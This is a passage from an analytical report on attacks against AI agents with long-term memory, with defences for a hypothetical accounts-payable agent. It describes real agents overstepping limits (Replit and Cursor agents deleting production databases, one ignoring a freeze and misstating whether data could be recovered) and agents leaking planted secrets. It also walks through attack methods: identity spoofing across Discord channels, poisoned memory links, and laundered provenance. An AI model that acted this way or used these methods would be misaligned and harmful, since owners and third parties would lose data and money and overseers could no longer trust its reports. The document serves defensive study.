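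In one case, a researcher tried to impersonate Chris, the owner of an agent called Ash, by changing their Discord display name to Chris's. This failed in the channel where Ash had already marked the researcher as suspicious, because Ash compared the permanent user IDs. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash could not access the earlier conversation there and accepted the researcher as Chris. It then deleted its memory files, changed its name and gave the researcher administrative control.

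Retained context would have protected Ash here. Most of the attack tests treat memory as something an attacker can exploit, but an agent that keeps no record of a suspected impostor lets that person try again in every channel. A payments agent that turned away someone posing as Northfield by email should still have that on record when the same person tries the supplier chat. Shapira and colleagues point out that storing the owner's permanent user number in the agent's instructions would close this hole, but that fix would work only on Discord.

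In another case, a researcher persuaded Ash to write a "constitution" for the Discord server with him. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher could still edit the document. He later added a list of banned members and special days on which agents had to behave in certain ways. When prompted to check the document, Ash removed people from the server and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also shared the link with another agent without being asked.

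The entry in Ash's memory was harmless when Ash saved it and never changed afterwards. A filter that inspected each new memory would have found only a link to a document that Ash had helped to write. The payments agent could be vulnerable in the same way if it saved a note that Northfield's website lists its current bank details. To catch this, a company would have to check who can edit the page as well as what the note contains.

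Unclear authority caused trouble more often than disguise did. A stranger mentioned the name of the owner of Jarvis, one of the agents, described an urgent project and asked for a list of recent emails, then for their contents. Jarvis had refused a direct request for a social security number, but it now disclosed that number and a bank account number, both planted by the researchers. Other agents ran commands and moved files for almost anyone whose request didn't look harmful. Shapira and colleagues say that the agents lacked a "stakeholder model", a reliable representation of whom they serve and what they owe to everyone else.

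Yet when the same stranger claimed that the bank account number was wrong and asked Jarvis to correct the stored email, Jarvis refused. The stranger correctly argued that Jarvis had the technical means to do it, but Jarvis would use only the normal email interface. In accounts payable, altering the account number would usually be a more expensive mistake than leaking it, as Jarvis had done.

The agents also resisted other attacks. One agent rejected hostile instructions in encoded text, in an image and in fake administrator commands, including more than 14 variations of the fake commands. The two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, dismissed an email whose sender claimed to be their owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. But their check was poor, because they asked for confirmation through the Discord account that the email described as stolen. In a separate case,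 Doug refused a request to move a file and Mira complied. Doug then warned Mira about the pattern, and Mira adopted the stricter policy. Agents that share information can therefore spread caution as well as false memories.

Several of the failed attempts looked like attacks, with fake system messages or talk of stolen accounts, while many of the successful ones looked like ordinary requests. Similarly, in Anthropic's shop, Claudius refused requests for harmful items but gave away tungsten cubes. The study can't show how strong this pattern is, because Shapira and colleagues set out to prove that such failures are possible, did not estimate how often they occur, and did not record every failed attempt. *ClawSafety* (2026), which measures failure rates in controlled tests, also describes their work as a search for types of failure.

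The agents were also less independent than one would expect from the set-up. Their scheduled tasks often failed to run, and people started most of the agents' actions. The study is therefore better evidence of how agents respond to people than of how they act when left alone.

### People who adjust their requests

Unlike a fixed attack text, a human attacker can react to the agent's answer. The researchers tried several times to impersonate an agent's owner before one of them found that a new channel worked. Anthropic's employees moved from asking for discounts to inventing votes. A supplier who deals with the payments agent every week learns which excuses it accepts, but a test that sends each agent one prepared email measures only how it handles the first attempt.

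Such people may also have a real grievance. Ash had published a post that named six researchers without their consent, and one of them complained. Ash apologised and offered to remove the name, but the researcher rejected this and each later offer as insufficient. Ash went on to delete all the researchers' names from its memory files, showed what it had removed, and finally agreed to leave the server, though it refused to delete its whole memory file. Shapira and colleagues suspect that training to be helpful and to respond to distress made these concessions possible.

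A filter for hostile instructions would have found little to flag, because the complaint was justified and each demand was in plain language. A supplier that the company has paid late could put the same pressure on the payments agent, asking first for an apology, then for immediate payment, then for an exception to the approval limit. Ash's owner, who happened to be following the conversation, ended the dispute with one message telling Ash it could stay.

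## Company incidents and surveys

In the field trials, the agents' owners expected mistakes, and someone was usually close enough to step in. Outside those trials, AI products now have access to customer records, user accounts and live databases, and some have caused losses. Four cases are fairly well documented because a supplier, an investigator or the victim published an account. None of the published accounts lists anything stored in an agent's long-term memory as a cause.

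### Stolen keys to a sales chatbot

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to customers. Its owner, Salesloft, connects it to other business software, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records. For each connection, Drift held a standing credential called an OAuth token, which lets one program use an account in another without the password.

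According to The Record's *Salesloft*, an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025 and explored the company's systems during that time. The intruder then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the theft of customer data from 8 August to at least 18 August. The intruder exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts and searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. On 9 August, the intruder also used Drift's tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

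Salesloft announced on 20 August that it had detected a security issue, and worked with Salesforce to cancel the tokens the same day. That was 12 days after the first known theft of data and about five months after the first break-in. Krebs on Security (2025) points out that Salesloft's notice asked customers to reconnect Drift but did not mention stolen tokens. Google disclosed the theft on 26 August.

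Google knew of at least 700 victims. Much of the stolen data was business contact details and support tickets, but customers sometimes put passwords in those tickets. Wealthsimple, a Canadian investment service, lost government identity documents and account numbers, but no money.

The intruder used a valid token to access Salesforce directly, without going through the chatbot. The attack involved neither memory nor prompt injection, so a filter on what the model read would not have detected it. If the vendor of the payments agent stored the agent's key to the ledger, a break-in at the vendor would expose the company in the same way.

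The intruder deleted the query jobs, but Larsen and colleagues report that this did not affect the logs, so the affected companies could still search them for signs of what the intruder had taken.

### Password resets for strangers

Meta runs an AI support tool that can email password reset links to people who are locked out of their Instagram accounts. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that the system did not properly check whether the email address a person gave belonged to the account. Anyone could therefore name someone else's account, have the link sent to their own address, and set a new password. They could then log in unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity.

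The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected by the Meta breach. They say the breach occurred on 17 April and Meta discovered it on 31 May, 44 days later. The true number of victims is probably lower than 20,225. Meta calls its count of 37 people in Nebraska an upper bound because some of them may have reset their own passwords, and it presumably counted the national total the same way.

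Meta didn't explain in its letter how it discovered the problem. On the same day, according to Krebs on Security (2026), word of the trick began to spread on Telegram, and that weekend intruders put pro-Iranian messages on the Obama White House's Instagram account. This publicity may well have alerted Meta. MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026) relays a report by 404 Media that hackers had known of the flaw since March, which would make the delay longer still. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that takeovers continued for a day after Meta declared the problem fixed.

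Torres and colleagues cite this case as evidence that people can easily manipulate agents with false information. Meta wrote that the tool "functioned as intended" and that the bug was in "a separate code path". Meta has an interest in clearing its AI product, but the two descriptions are compatible. The attackers made a false request, the assistant passed it on, and no software behind the assistant refused it. A stricter model might have turned some attackers away, but checking the address against the account would have stopped all of these resets. Meta promised to add that check before relaunching the tool.

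Meta's letter does not mention memory, and an attacker did not need it, because a takeover required only one reset request. The cause was excessive permissions. The payments agent would have the same weakness if it could change a supplier's bank details and the payment system accepted the change without a recorded phone call.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a Replit agent that builds software from plain-language requests. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze, during which the agent was supposed to change nothing. He discovered the deletion while working with the agent, which told him that he could not restore the data. But in a post that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that the restoration did work.

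When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had panicked and ignored his instructions. This explanation got a lot of attention, but it is poor evidence of the cause, because a model asked to explain an earlier action generates a plausible account from whatever is in its context window. The agent was also wrong about whether he could recover the data.

Fortune's account doesn't establish whether the freeze instruction dropped out of the context window, as instructions did in the compaction experiments, or the agent ignored it. The cause Replit confirmed was excessive permissions. An agent doing development work could delete production data, the live records that a business depends on. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called this unacceptable and began to separate development and production databases automatically.

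Nine months later, a similar accident happened at PocketOS, whose software runs reservations and payments for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a Cursor coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and its backups in a single request to Railway, the hosting company. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. The damage would have been easy to notice because the customers' reservation system was down.

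Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, explains that the agent found an access token stored on the user's computer and used it to delete the data. Railway's software treated the request like any other with a valid token. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. The token had broad permissions, Railway did not ask for confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume as the live data.

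The cause was a standing credential with too many permissions. A hurried employee or a faulty script with that token could have done the same damage. The agent found the token and decided to use it, which is harder to prevent when the agent can search the whole computer. In the published accounts, the agent's memory played no role.

Railway recovered the data within three days. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway had already delayed some deletions by 48 hours so that customers could reverse them, and then extended the delay to the kind of request the agent had made. The delay would help whatever the reason for a deletion. Payments are harder to protect this way, because a company can hold a payment for two days but usually can't recall the money once a fraudster has moved it.

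The four cases and the planted recommendations that Microsoft found therefore don't show that memory is already a common cause of losses. But the cases are relevant to persistent agents, which need standing credentials to do their jobs. If the payments agent's key can change bank details as well as read invoices, a thief can misuse the key without touching the agent's memory, and a false memory can do more damage than it could if the key only read invoices.

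### What public counts include

Four cases are too few to show what usually goes wrong. Cyera, which sells data security, tried to count many more in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*. According to RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, the researchers reviewed 7,246 public reports of incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. Of these, 344 concerned companies. In 188 cases, a company's own agents caused harm without an outside attacker or a malicious employee.

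The researchers recorded actual damage in 137 cases, including 65 in which deletions caused data loss. In nearly every case, the agent had access to a command line or a code repository and did not ask for confirmation before running dangerous commands. Cyera estimates that requiring a person to approve irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 cases. Cyera sells a product called Agent Guardian, so it benefits if companies worry about their agents, but its account is consistent with both database deletions.

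Deletions make up 47% of the cases with actual damage, but probably a smaller share of all the damage agents cause. The owner of a deleted database notices quickly and can often tell which program did it. A payment based on a false note, as in the Northfield fraud, is much harder to trace to an agent, so a count of public reports would probably miss it.

Public entries can also be wrong about the harm. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) lists "permanent data loss" for the Replit case, although Lemkin got his data back. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the database. The OECD labels both summaries as AI-generated. The PocketOS entry may predate the recovery, but anyone adding up losses from these entries would count two that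 the companies had reversed.

Sometimes the parties disagree about whether an agent was involved. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of a finished season of the Swedish version of *The Challenge*. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted it. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor". Both could be right if a person gave the agent access it should not have had. Whether the case counts as an agent incident depends on which account one believes.

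### What the surveys measure

Surveys could reach companies that never publish their failures, but many of the widely repeated figures come from firms that sell security. The table lists the figures on incidents, visibility and testing.

| Finding | Original source | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| 86% of organisations had at least one AI-related security incident in the past year | Cisco's *Cybersecurity Readiness Index*, 2025 | Cisco sells security products |
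| 60% cannot see the specific prompts that employees send to generative AI tools | The same survey | The same |
| 66% regularly carry out formal tests of their AI systems | HackerOne's *AI Security Gap* study, 2026 | HackerOne sells security testing |
| 20% of breaches involved shadow AI, meaning tools that staff use without approval | IBM data | IBM sells security products |

The two Cisco figures and the IBM figure come from an ITWeb article, which takes them from a paper by SANS, a security training organisation. The security vendor AlgoSec sponsored that paper. The HackerOne figure comes from *Why agentic AI is no longer a free magic tool*, a TechRadar opinion article by HackerOne's chief product officer. Neither article gives a sample size or the wording of a question, so readers can't tell whether the respondents were typical companies or whether the surveys defined "AI-related".

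A firm's commercial interest affects which questions it asks and which answers it publicises, though it doesn't make the figures false. TechRadar's article compares the 66% of enterprises that regularly test their AI systems with the 94% that expanded their use of AI, and concludes that worrying gaps are opening up. The same result could be reported more positively, as two-thirds of enterprises already testing regularly, but a firm that sells tests has little reason to present it that way.

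None of the four findings is specifically about persistent agents. The 60% figure concerns what employees type, but nobody types anything when a timer starts the payments agent. A company could see every prompt its staff wrote and still have no record of what that agent stored.

ITWeb warns that autonomous systems are starting to change live infrastructure before companies have reliable inventories, clear ownership or audit trails. That seems plausible, but the article gives no figure for any of the three. The closest is its figure for shadow AI, since companies can't list unapproved tools they don't know about. That figure covers only companies that had a breach. ITWeb also reports that breaches involving shadow AI cost $670,000 more on average. The unapproved tools may not have caused the extra cost, because companies that lose track of software may have weak security in other ways too.

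Better survey questions would be fairly easy to write. A survey could ask how many agents hold credentials to a business system, and how many of those have a named employee responsible for them. It could also ask respondents to pick one action an agent took last month and try to find its log entry. These questions would give a better idea of how well companies keep track of their agents than asking whether respondents feel in control.

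### Why the numbers disagree

Cisco's 86% seems hard to reconcile with Cyera's 344 company cases in almost three years. This is partly because the two sources count different things. An incident database counts the Drift theft as one event, but all 700 victims could truthfully report an AI-related security incident in a survey, even though no model had done anything wrong. A company that received a phishing email written by a chatbot could perhaps do the same. Cyera defined its 188 cases much more narrowly, excluding every case with an attacker.

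Companies also disclose selectively. In September 2025, The Hacker News (2025) counted 22 companies that had confirmed that the Drift breach affected them. Against Google's figure of at least 700 victims, that is

22 / 700 ≈ 3%.

More companies may have come forward later. Still, the breach was widely reported and the supplier was at fault, so admitting to it was less embarrassing for a company than admitting that its own agent had paid a fraudster.

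The earlier estimate of how many memory attacks could stay out of public view assumed that a company would publish one case in ten once it had noticed the harm and traced it to memory. If the Drift rate applied instead, the chance that any given attack becomes public would fall to

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.031 ≈ 0.0003.

The chance that 1,000 attacks produce no public case would then rise from 37% to about 73%. For 5,000 attacks, it would rise from less than 1% to about 21%. Two of the three probabilities are still invented, and a breach at a supplier differs from a poisoned memory. But if companies disclose as rarely as they did after Drift, the absence of public cases is even weaker evidence of safety.

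Surveys have less of that problem because respondents can usually answer in confidence, but they can't report what they never noticed. In October 2026, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, announced that AI models under test had entered Indian organisations' live systems and read confidential records. According to The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026), none of the affected organisations had detected the intrusions themselves. The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* adds that the developers found the intrusions in internal reviews and that the models had used exposed credentials. These were outside models, not the organisations' own business agents, but a survey of those organisations before the warning would still have missed the intrusions, even if every organisation had answered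 honestly.

Cisco's own figures suggest how common such blind spots could be. If both percentages cover the same respondents, at least

86% + 60% − 100% = 46%

of organisations reported an incident while being unable to see what their employees asked AI tools to do. They must have learned of those incidents in some other way, and may have missed others. A loose definition pushes the survey figure up and missed incidents push it down, so the 86% is neither an upper nor a lower limit on how many companies had a serious problem with AI.

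## Tests of defences for the memory

A company can defend against false memories at five points: when the hostile text arrives, when the agent writes a note, while the note is in storage, when the agent retrieves it, and when the agent acts on it. A defence needs different information at each point, and how well it works depends largely on whether it has that information.

| Where the defence acts | Example for the March form from Northfield | What it has to know |
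|---|---|---|
| Incoming content | A filter inspects the form | What a hostile document looks like |
| Write | A rule stops the agent from noting new bank details | Which facts the agent may store, and from whom |
| Storage | The note carries its source and an expiry date | Where the text came from, even after rewriting |
| Retrieval | The search ranks suppliers' claims below those of staff | How far to trust each source |
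| Action | The payment system requires a recorded phone call | Whether someone independent has confirmed the account |

### Filters on incoming documents

Dash and colleagues tested four existing prompt-injection filters on attacks from MPBench, then retrained or adapted three of the filters for memory poisoning and tested them again. "Overt" attacks in the table contain recognisable signs such as an instruction to remember something, while "plain" attacks read like ordinary content. The last column is the share of harmless documents that each filter flagged.

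| Filter | All attacks caught | Overt attacks caught | Plain attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 84.44% | 42.50% | 1.00% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60% | 74.45% | 42.34% | 2.67% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 68.33% | 28.34% | 45.00% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00% | 72.78% | 43.33% | 8.67% |
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% | 0.33% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67% | 48.33% | 46.66% | 5.33% |
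| DataFilter | 23.00% | 28.86% | 10.74% | 53.33% |

PromptArmor did best, probably because it uses a language model with 70 billion parameters as its judge. Adapting it made it slightly worse. Retraining helped PIGuard catch far more plain attacks, but its false alarms rose sixteenfold. Dash and colleagues conclude that retraining brought no meaningful improvement, which slightly understates the gain for CommandSans, whose false alarms fell from 45% to under 9%. No version of any filter caught half of the plain attacks.

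PromptArmor's overall figure depends on the mix of attacks. It matches a test with three overt attacks for every two plain ones:

0.6 × 84.44% + 0.4 × 42.50% ≈ 67.7%.

The Northfield form contains a false statement but no instruction, so 42.50% is the relevant figure for it. An attacker who knows the company uses a filter would also have good reason to choose plain wording.

### How many alarms are real

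Hostile documents are rare, which makes even a low rate of false alarms expensive. Suppose, as in the earlier exposure sum, that one document in 10,000 is hostile. For every 10,000 documents, PromptArmor would raise on average

1 × 0.6767 ≈ 0.68 true alarms and 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100 false ones,

so the share of alarms that are real is

0.68 / (0.68 + 100) ≈ 0.7%,

or about one in 150. An agent that reads 50,000 documents a year would produce about two alarms per working day. A clerk could check that many, but would see a real one only about every 15 weeks and might well start dismissing them unread. The clerk would also have to work out what was wrong with the Northfield form, which looks normal unless someone asks accounts payable whether it made the phone call.

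When attacks are this rare, reducing false alarms helps the clerk more than catching more attacks. The original PIGuard catches far fewer attacks than PromptArmor, but about one in 88 of its alarms would be real, compared with about one in 1,100 after retraining. If a filter caught every attack but also flagged 1% of harmless documents, only one in 101 of its alarms would be real.

The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain. MPBench includes 2,997 harmless examples, but the published rates are consistent with a sample of 300, in which 1% is three documents. Three false alarms in 300 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.3% to 2.9%, or roughly 30 to 290 false alarms per 10,000 harmless documents.

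### Scanners and probes

Pulipaka and colleagues tested scanners that try to find and remove only the hostile passage in a document before the assistant reads it, so that a genuine invoice could still get through. The best scanner, based on the model Gemma-4-26B, scored above 0.96 for locating the passage.

They also tested activation probes. As a model processes a document, it computes lists of numbers called activations, and a probe is a small classifier trained to recognise the pattern an attack leaves in them. The usual measure of such a classifier is AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen hostile document a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The best probes on a single layer scored between 0.93 and 0.99 across six models, and 125 training documents were enough for a score above 0.95.

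A company that uses GPT-5.5 or Claude over the internet receives text, not activations, so it can't run a probe itself. The model's developer would have to run it, or the company would have to switch to a model that it hosts. A probe from another model is a poor substitute. Transferred probes scored 0.48 to 0.54, which is close to guessing, when a simple method was used to match the two models' activations. A better method raised the scores to 0.74 to 0.85, but any such matching needs activations from both models.

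A probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms at the threshold a company would use. The hostile documents in these tests contained wording designed to make a model save something, so it is unclear whether a probe would detect a false statement without such wording.

### Warning the model before it writes

The simplest defence when an agent writes to its memory is to tell the model what not to store. Pulipaka and colleagues did this through prompt hardening, adding instructions to the system prompt against forming memories from outside content. They wrote one version by hand and produced another with GEPA, an automatic method that repeatedly revised the instructions to resist attacks. They also tried marking, in which the harness puts outside text inside tags and reminds the model not to store anything from it.

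They then reran the search for attack wording with access to the defended prompt format, so that the attacker could adapt to the defence. The table shows how often models with a memory tool stored false claims about the user.

| Model | No defence | GEPA instructions, original attack | GEPA instructions, adapted attack | Handwritten instructions and marking, original attack | Handwritten instructions and marking, adapted attack |
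|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.0% | 2.6% | 16.0% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 1.2% | 15.2% | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 6.2% | 64.6% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 0.4% | 25.2% | 68.2% | 56.4% |

Claude and Gemini stored almost nothing with either defence. On Kimi, the GEPA instructions seemed to work until the attacker adapted, when the write rate rose from 6.2% to 64.6%. Handwritten instructions with marking kept Kimi near 3%, but the same combination left DeepSeek above 50%. A company would therefore have to test the defence on its own model, and test it again after changing models. (The paper's text gives 21.8% for DeepSeek where its table has 25.2%.)

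The adapted attack sometimes did worse than the original, for example on DeepSeek with marking. The search evidently did not find the best wording, so a more patient attacker might do better.

Pulipaka and colleagues checked that models with either set of instructions still saved a memory when the user directly asked. That is reassuring for a personal assistant, but the payments agent has no user making such requests. Nearly everything it needs to remember about Northfield comes from Northfield, so if it obeyed an instruction to store nothing from outside documents, it would never learn the supplier's payment terms.

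### Checks between the model and the store

Dash and colleagues argue that defences should act when the agent writes to memory, because software can then compare the entry with what the agent is allowed to store. The simplest step they propose is a narrow, precise policy on what to save. Their results give this some support, since OpenClaw, which has a more conservative policy, had much lower write rates than HERMES.

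Moving a filter from the inbox to the memory store doesn't help if the filter still only inspects the wording. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested this on Aegis, an open-source memory layer from his own company, Quantify Labs. He took 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories, and had a model write three short exchanges asserting a wrong answer to each. In one case, the user had 20 playlists and the false entries gave the number as 15. The filter on writes refused none of the 360 entries, which made up 1.2% of the memory and cut the share of correct answers from 85% to 30%.

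In a separate test, the filter did catch 83.2% of the prompt injections hidden in tool results. The paper's abstract pairs that figure with a false-alarm rate of 1.5% on harmless text containing suspicious words, but the results show a rate of 3.5% for that version of the filter. The 1.5% rate belongs to a simpler version, which caught 62.0% of the injections, all through a component that looks for passwords and keys.

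Karunanidhi argues that no filter can tell a false statement from a true one by its text alone. That seems right for the Northfield note. To verify whether accounts payable phoned the supplier, a write check has to consult the company's phone records or ask someone.

Microsoft describes a combination of checks for the memory of Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant. Classifiers look for prompt injection and strip it out before anything is written. A check called Task Adherence then compares each explicit memory write with what the user wanted. Microsoft also sets out five design principles:

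1. Establish the user's intent and the source of the information before storing it.
2. Enforce access limits with fixed software outside the model.
3. Reassess each memory for relevance, freshness and tampering before using it.
4. Give security teams records of the memory's whole life.
5. Let users review, edit and delete what the system remembers.

These checks are Microsoft's stated practice, and it gives no success rates for them. Microsoft describes Task Adherence as covering explicit writes to memory, so it may miss summaries that software stores automatically. Comparing a write with the user's intent is also harder when a timer started the session.

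### Keeping outside text out of memory

A stricter approach, called source isolation, keeps text out of memory because of where it came from, regardless of what it contains. In *Trojan Hippo*, Das, Piet and colleagues tested two forms of it on their email assistant, along with a limit on entry length and a block on sending email. For each defence, they ran a new search for attack emails that would get past it.

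They measured usefulness on seven kinds of task, such as recalling something the user said or replying to an email. The average can hide the complete loss of one kind, so they also report the harmonic mean,

7 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₇),

where each x is the success rate on one kind of task. If any rate is zero, they count the harmonic mean as zero. These are the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a memory that searches past conversations, 100 sessions after the attack.

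| Defence | Attack success | Average usefulness | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| Store only the user's own messages | 5% | 89% | 70% |
| Store nothing from a session once it has read email | 5% | 71% | 0% |
| Cut every entry to 80 characters | 30% | 89% | 88% |
| Block sending once the session has read email or a memory derived from it | 0% | 71% | 0% |

Each 5% rate is one case in 20. Gemini without memory also had a 5% rate, so the remaining successes may not have involved memory.

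Storing only the user's messages made the assistant forget its own earlier answers. Success on tasks that needed those answers fell from 95% to 25% with Gemini and from 100% to 0% with GPT-5 mini, although this defence looks like the best compromise in the table. Storing nothing after reading email did not affect other tasks, but the assistant could no longer do any task that depended on remembering something from the inbox.

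Either form of isolation would have a far greater drawback in accounts payable. The payments agent would remember almost nothing, because it reads email in every session and nobody types messages to it. Source isolation suits an assistant that mostly learns from its user and occasionally reads a web page.

The length limit splits or cuts off long attack texts. With Gemini, when the assistant kept a list of memories that was always in view, the attack succeeded in 85% of cases with or without the limit. The limit wouldn't stop the Northfield fraud either, because "Northfield's new bank details verified by phone" is only 47 characters long.

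### Labels and expiry dates

A company that wants its agent to learn from suppliers can instead store their statements with a label recording their source, but the label can be lost when a model summarises them. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, had models summarise what an agent had seen and found that the summaries often presented outside content as the user's own history. In their example, a web page proposes resuming a certain workflow, and the stored memory describes this as the user's usual practice. The summaries made this kind of error in 95.8–100% of cases on tasks drawn from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, even where few of the attacks went on to succeed.

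Their remedy, called PPMF, has software outside the model set the label. The software that receives an email records it as external, and the model can't change that record even if it rewrites the text. If a summary combines several sources, each claim gets only the authority of the least trusted source behind it. The March note might still read "Northfield's new account is verified", but its label would show that the claim came from outside.

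An expiry date also has to carry over when memory software rewrites a note. If notes lasted 30 days, the March note would be gone by the end of April, and the agent would have to stop at the unfamiliar account. But *MemoryDojo* found that memory software often creates or alters hostile entries after the original exposure. If each rewritten entry gets a new 30-day limit, the false claim can remain in memory after the original note's expiry date. Useful notes would expire too, including the one about the treasury's quarter-end freeze.

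There is much less evidence on expiry than on provenance. Karunanidhi's system lowers the rank of older memories, but he didn't measure that effect separately. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) examines the related problem of whether memory systems enforce the withdrawal of an entry. The case for short expiry dates therefore rests mainly on the arithmetic of the exposure sum.

### Ranking memories by trust

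Once entries have labels, the search can favour those from trusted sources. Aegis does this by adding a trust term to the similarity score. Leaving out its smaller terms, the score of an entry m for a request q is

score = wₛ · sim(q, m) + wₜ · τ(m),

where τ is 0 for outside content and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. An outside entry therefore ranks above an internal one when its advantage in similarity is greater than

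0.7 × wₜ / wₛ.

With the product's default weights (wₜ = 0.15 and wₛ = 0.60), that threshold is 0.175. The false entries had an advantage of 0.32, above the threshold, because they reused the wording of the questions. The default weights therefore had no measurable effect, with 31.7% of answers correct, compared with 30.0% without the trust term. Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.35 and 0.45, which raised the threshold to 0.544 and the share of correct answers to 47.5%.

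He also tested the stronger weighting without an attack. He labelled the genuine entries that contained the answers as outside content and added no false ones. The share of correct answers fell from 85.8% to 4.2% because the search no longer returned any of the entries that held the answers. About 96% of the responses were open refusals to answer, not invented facts.

Karunanidhi calls this a constructed worst case, and estimates that a system that gets a tenth of its evidence from outside would lose about a tenth of its answers. The payments agent is much closer to the worst case, because most of its information about suppliers came from the suppliers themselves. He proposes instead a quota on how much of the retrieved text can come from outside, but he hasn't built it. A quota would still let in the Northfield note if it was the best match, and that note alone is enough for the fraud.

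### Limits on what a memory can authorise

The last opportunity to stop the fraud is when the agent tries to pay. A check at that point doesn't have to detect the false note.

The block on sending tested in *Trojan Hippo* works this way. It reduced the attack's success to zero with every memory design on both models that the researchers attacked directly. But it stops a session that has read email from sending anything. An equivalent rule would stop the payments agent from preparing any payments.

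PPMF is more selective. It sorts actions by risk and allows a purchase only if the software itself has recorded the user's confirmation. The agent can still use an outside memory to choose which workflow to look at. In the synthetic tests by Xu and colleagues, an undefended agent with memories written by the model Qwen2.5-14B carried out the unauthorised action in 93.3% of cases. No such action got past PPMF in any test where the labels were intact, and actions the user had confirmed still went through.

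*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) adds a way for an agent to use outside information without a person's approval. If a payment relies on an account number from an untrusted source, either two independent trusted sources must confirm the number or a user must approve that exact payment. Louck used eight models to compare this rule with other grounds for trusting a memory. "Laundered" attacks hide the origin of false information, for example by passing it through the agent's own summary or a trusted tool that repeats it, or by planting several entries that agree.

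| Basis for allowing the action | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 84% | 68% |
| Controls that assume the memory is clean | 84% | 68% |
| How trustworthy the content looks | 0% | 68% |
| Recorded links between an entry and its sources | 0% | 47% |
| Fixed label of origin, plus independent confirmation or approval | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last row are to be expected, because an attack counts as successful if an action based on untrusted memory goes ahead, and the rule refuses exactly those actions unless someone confirms them. Louck also designed both the rule and the benchmark. The tests still show that his software applied the rule correctly across many models and attacks, including a version of the *Trojan Hippo* email attack. All legitimate actions with two confirmations went through, while those without them always needed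 a person's approval. He leaves open how often a real company would have two independent sources.

Independence matters more than the number of sources. Suppose that a fraudster has corrupted any given source with a probability of 1%. The chance that two unrelated sources are both corrupt is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or one in 10,000. If the second source copies from the first, the chance is still one in 100. In one of Louck's tests, two corrupted sources that depended on the same supplier of data defeated a simple count of confirmations in 67% of cases. A version that counted related sources once stopped all of them, but two corrupted sources that really were independent still succeeded 67% of the time.

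In the Northfield case, a bank's own service for checking who holds an account would be independent of the form, and so would a phone call by an employee to the number on file. A reply from Northfield's mailbox would not be independent, because the fraudster controls that mailbox. The ledger would not be independent either if the agent had already copied the new account number into it.

This is why limits on authority can work even when every earlier defence has failed. Whatever the agent's memory contains, the payment system has no record of a call, so it doesn't send the money. But the limit covers only the actions someone thought to restrict. Louck's rule doesn't stop a false memory from influencing an ordinary answer, so the agent could still give the treasury a wrong cash forecast.

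The restriction also has to cover the information the check relies on. If the payments agent can update Northfield's phone number from an email, the fraudster can also send a new number in March and answer the call in April.

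## Monitoring an agent over weeks and months

A payment system can stop a transfer to a changed account by waiting for a recorded phone call. But the payments agent also decides whom to pay early, which exceptions to grant and what to write down about a supplier. No fixed rule covers all of these decisions, so someone has to watch how the agent behaves. Checking each action as the agent takes it misses harm whose cause lies in an earlier session.

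### Why checking each action isn't enough

Suppose a person or a model carefully reviews the April payment to Northfield. The reviewer can read the whole session, including the invoice, the agent's note that the company has verified the new account, and the payment the agent is about to prepare.

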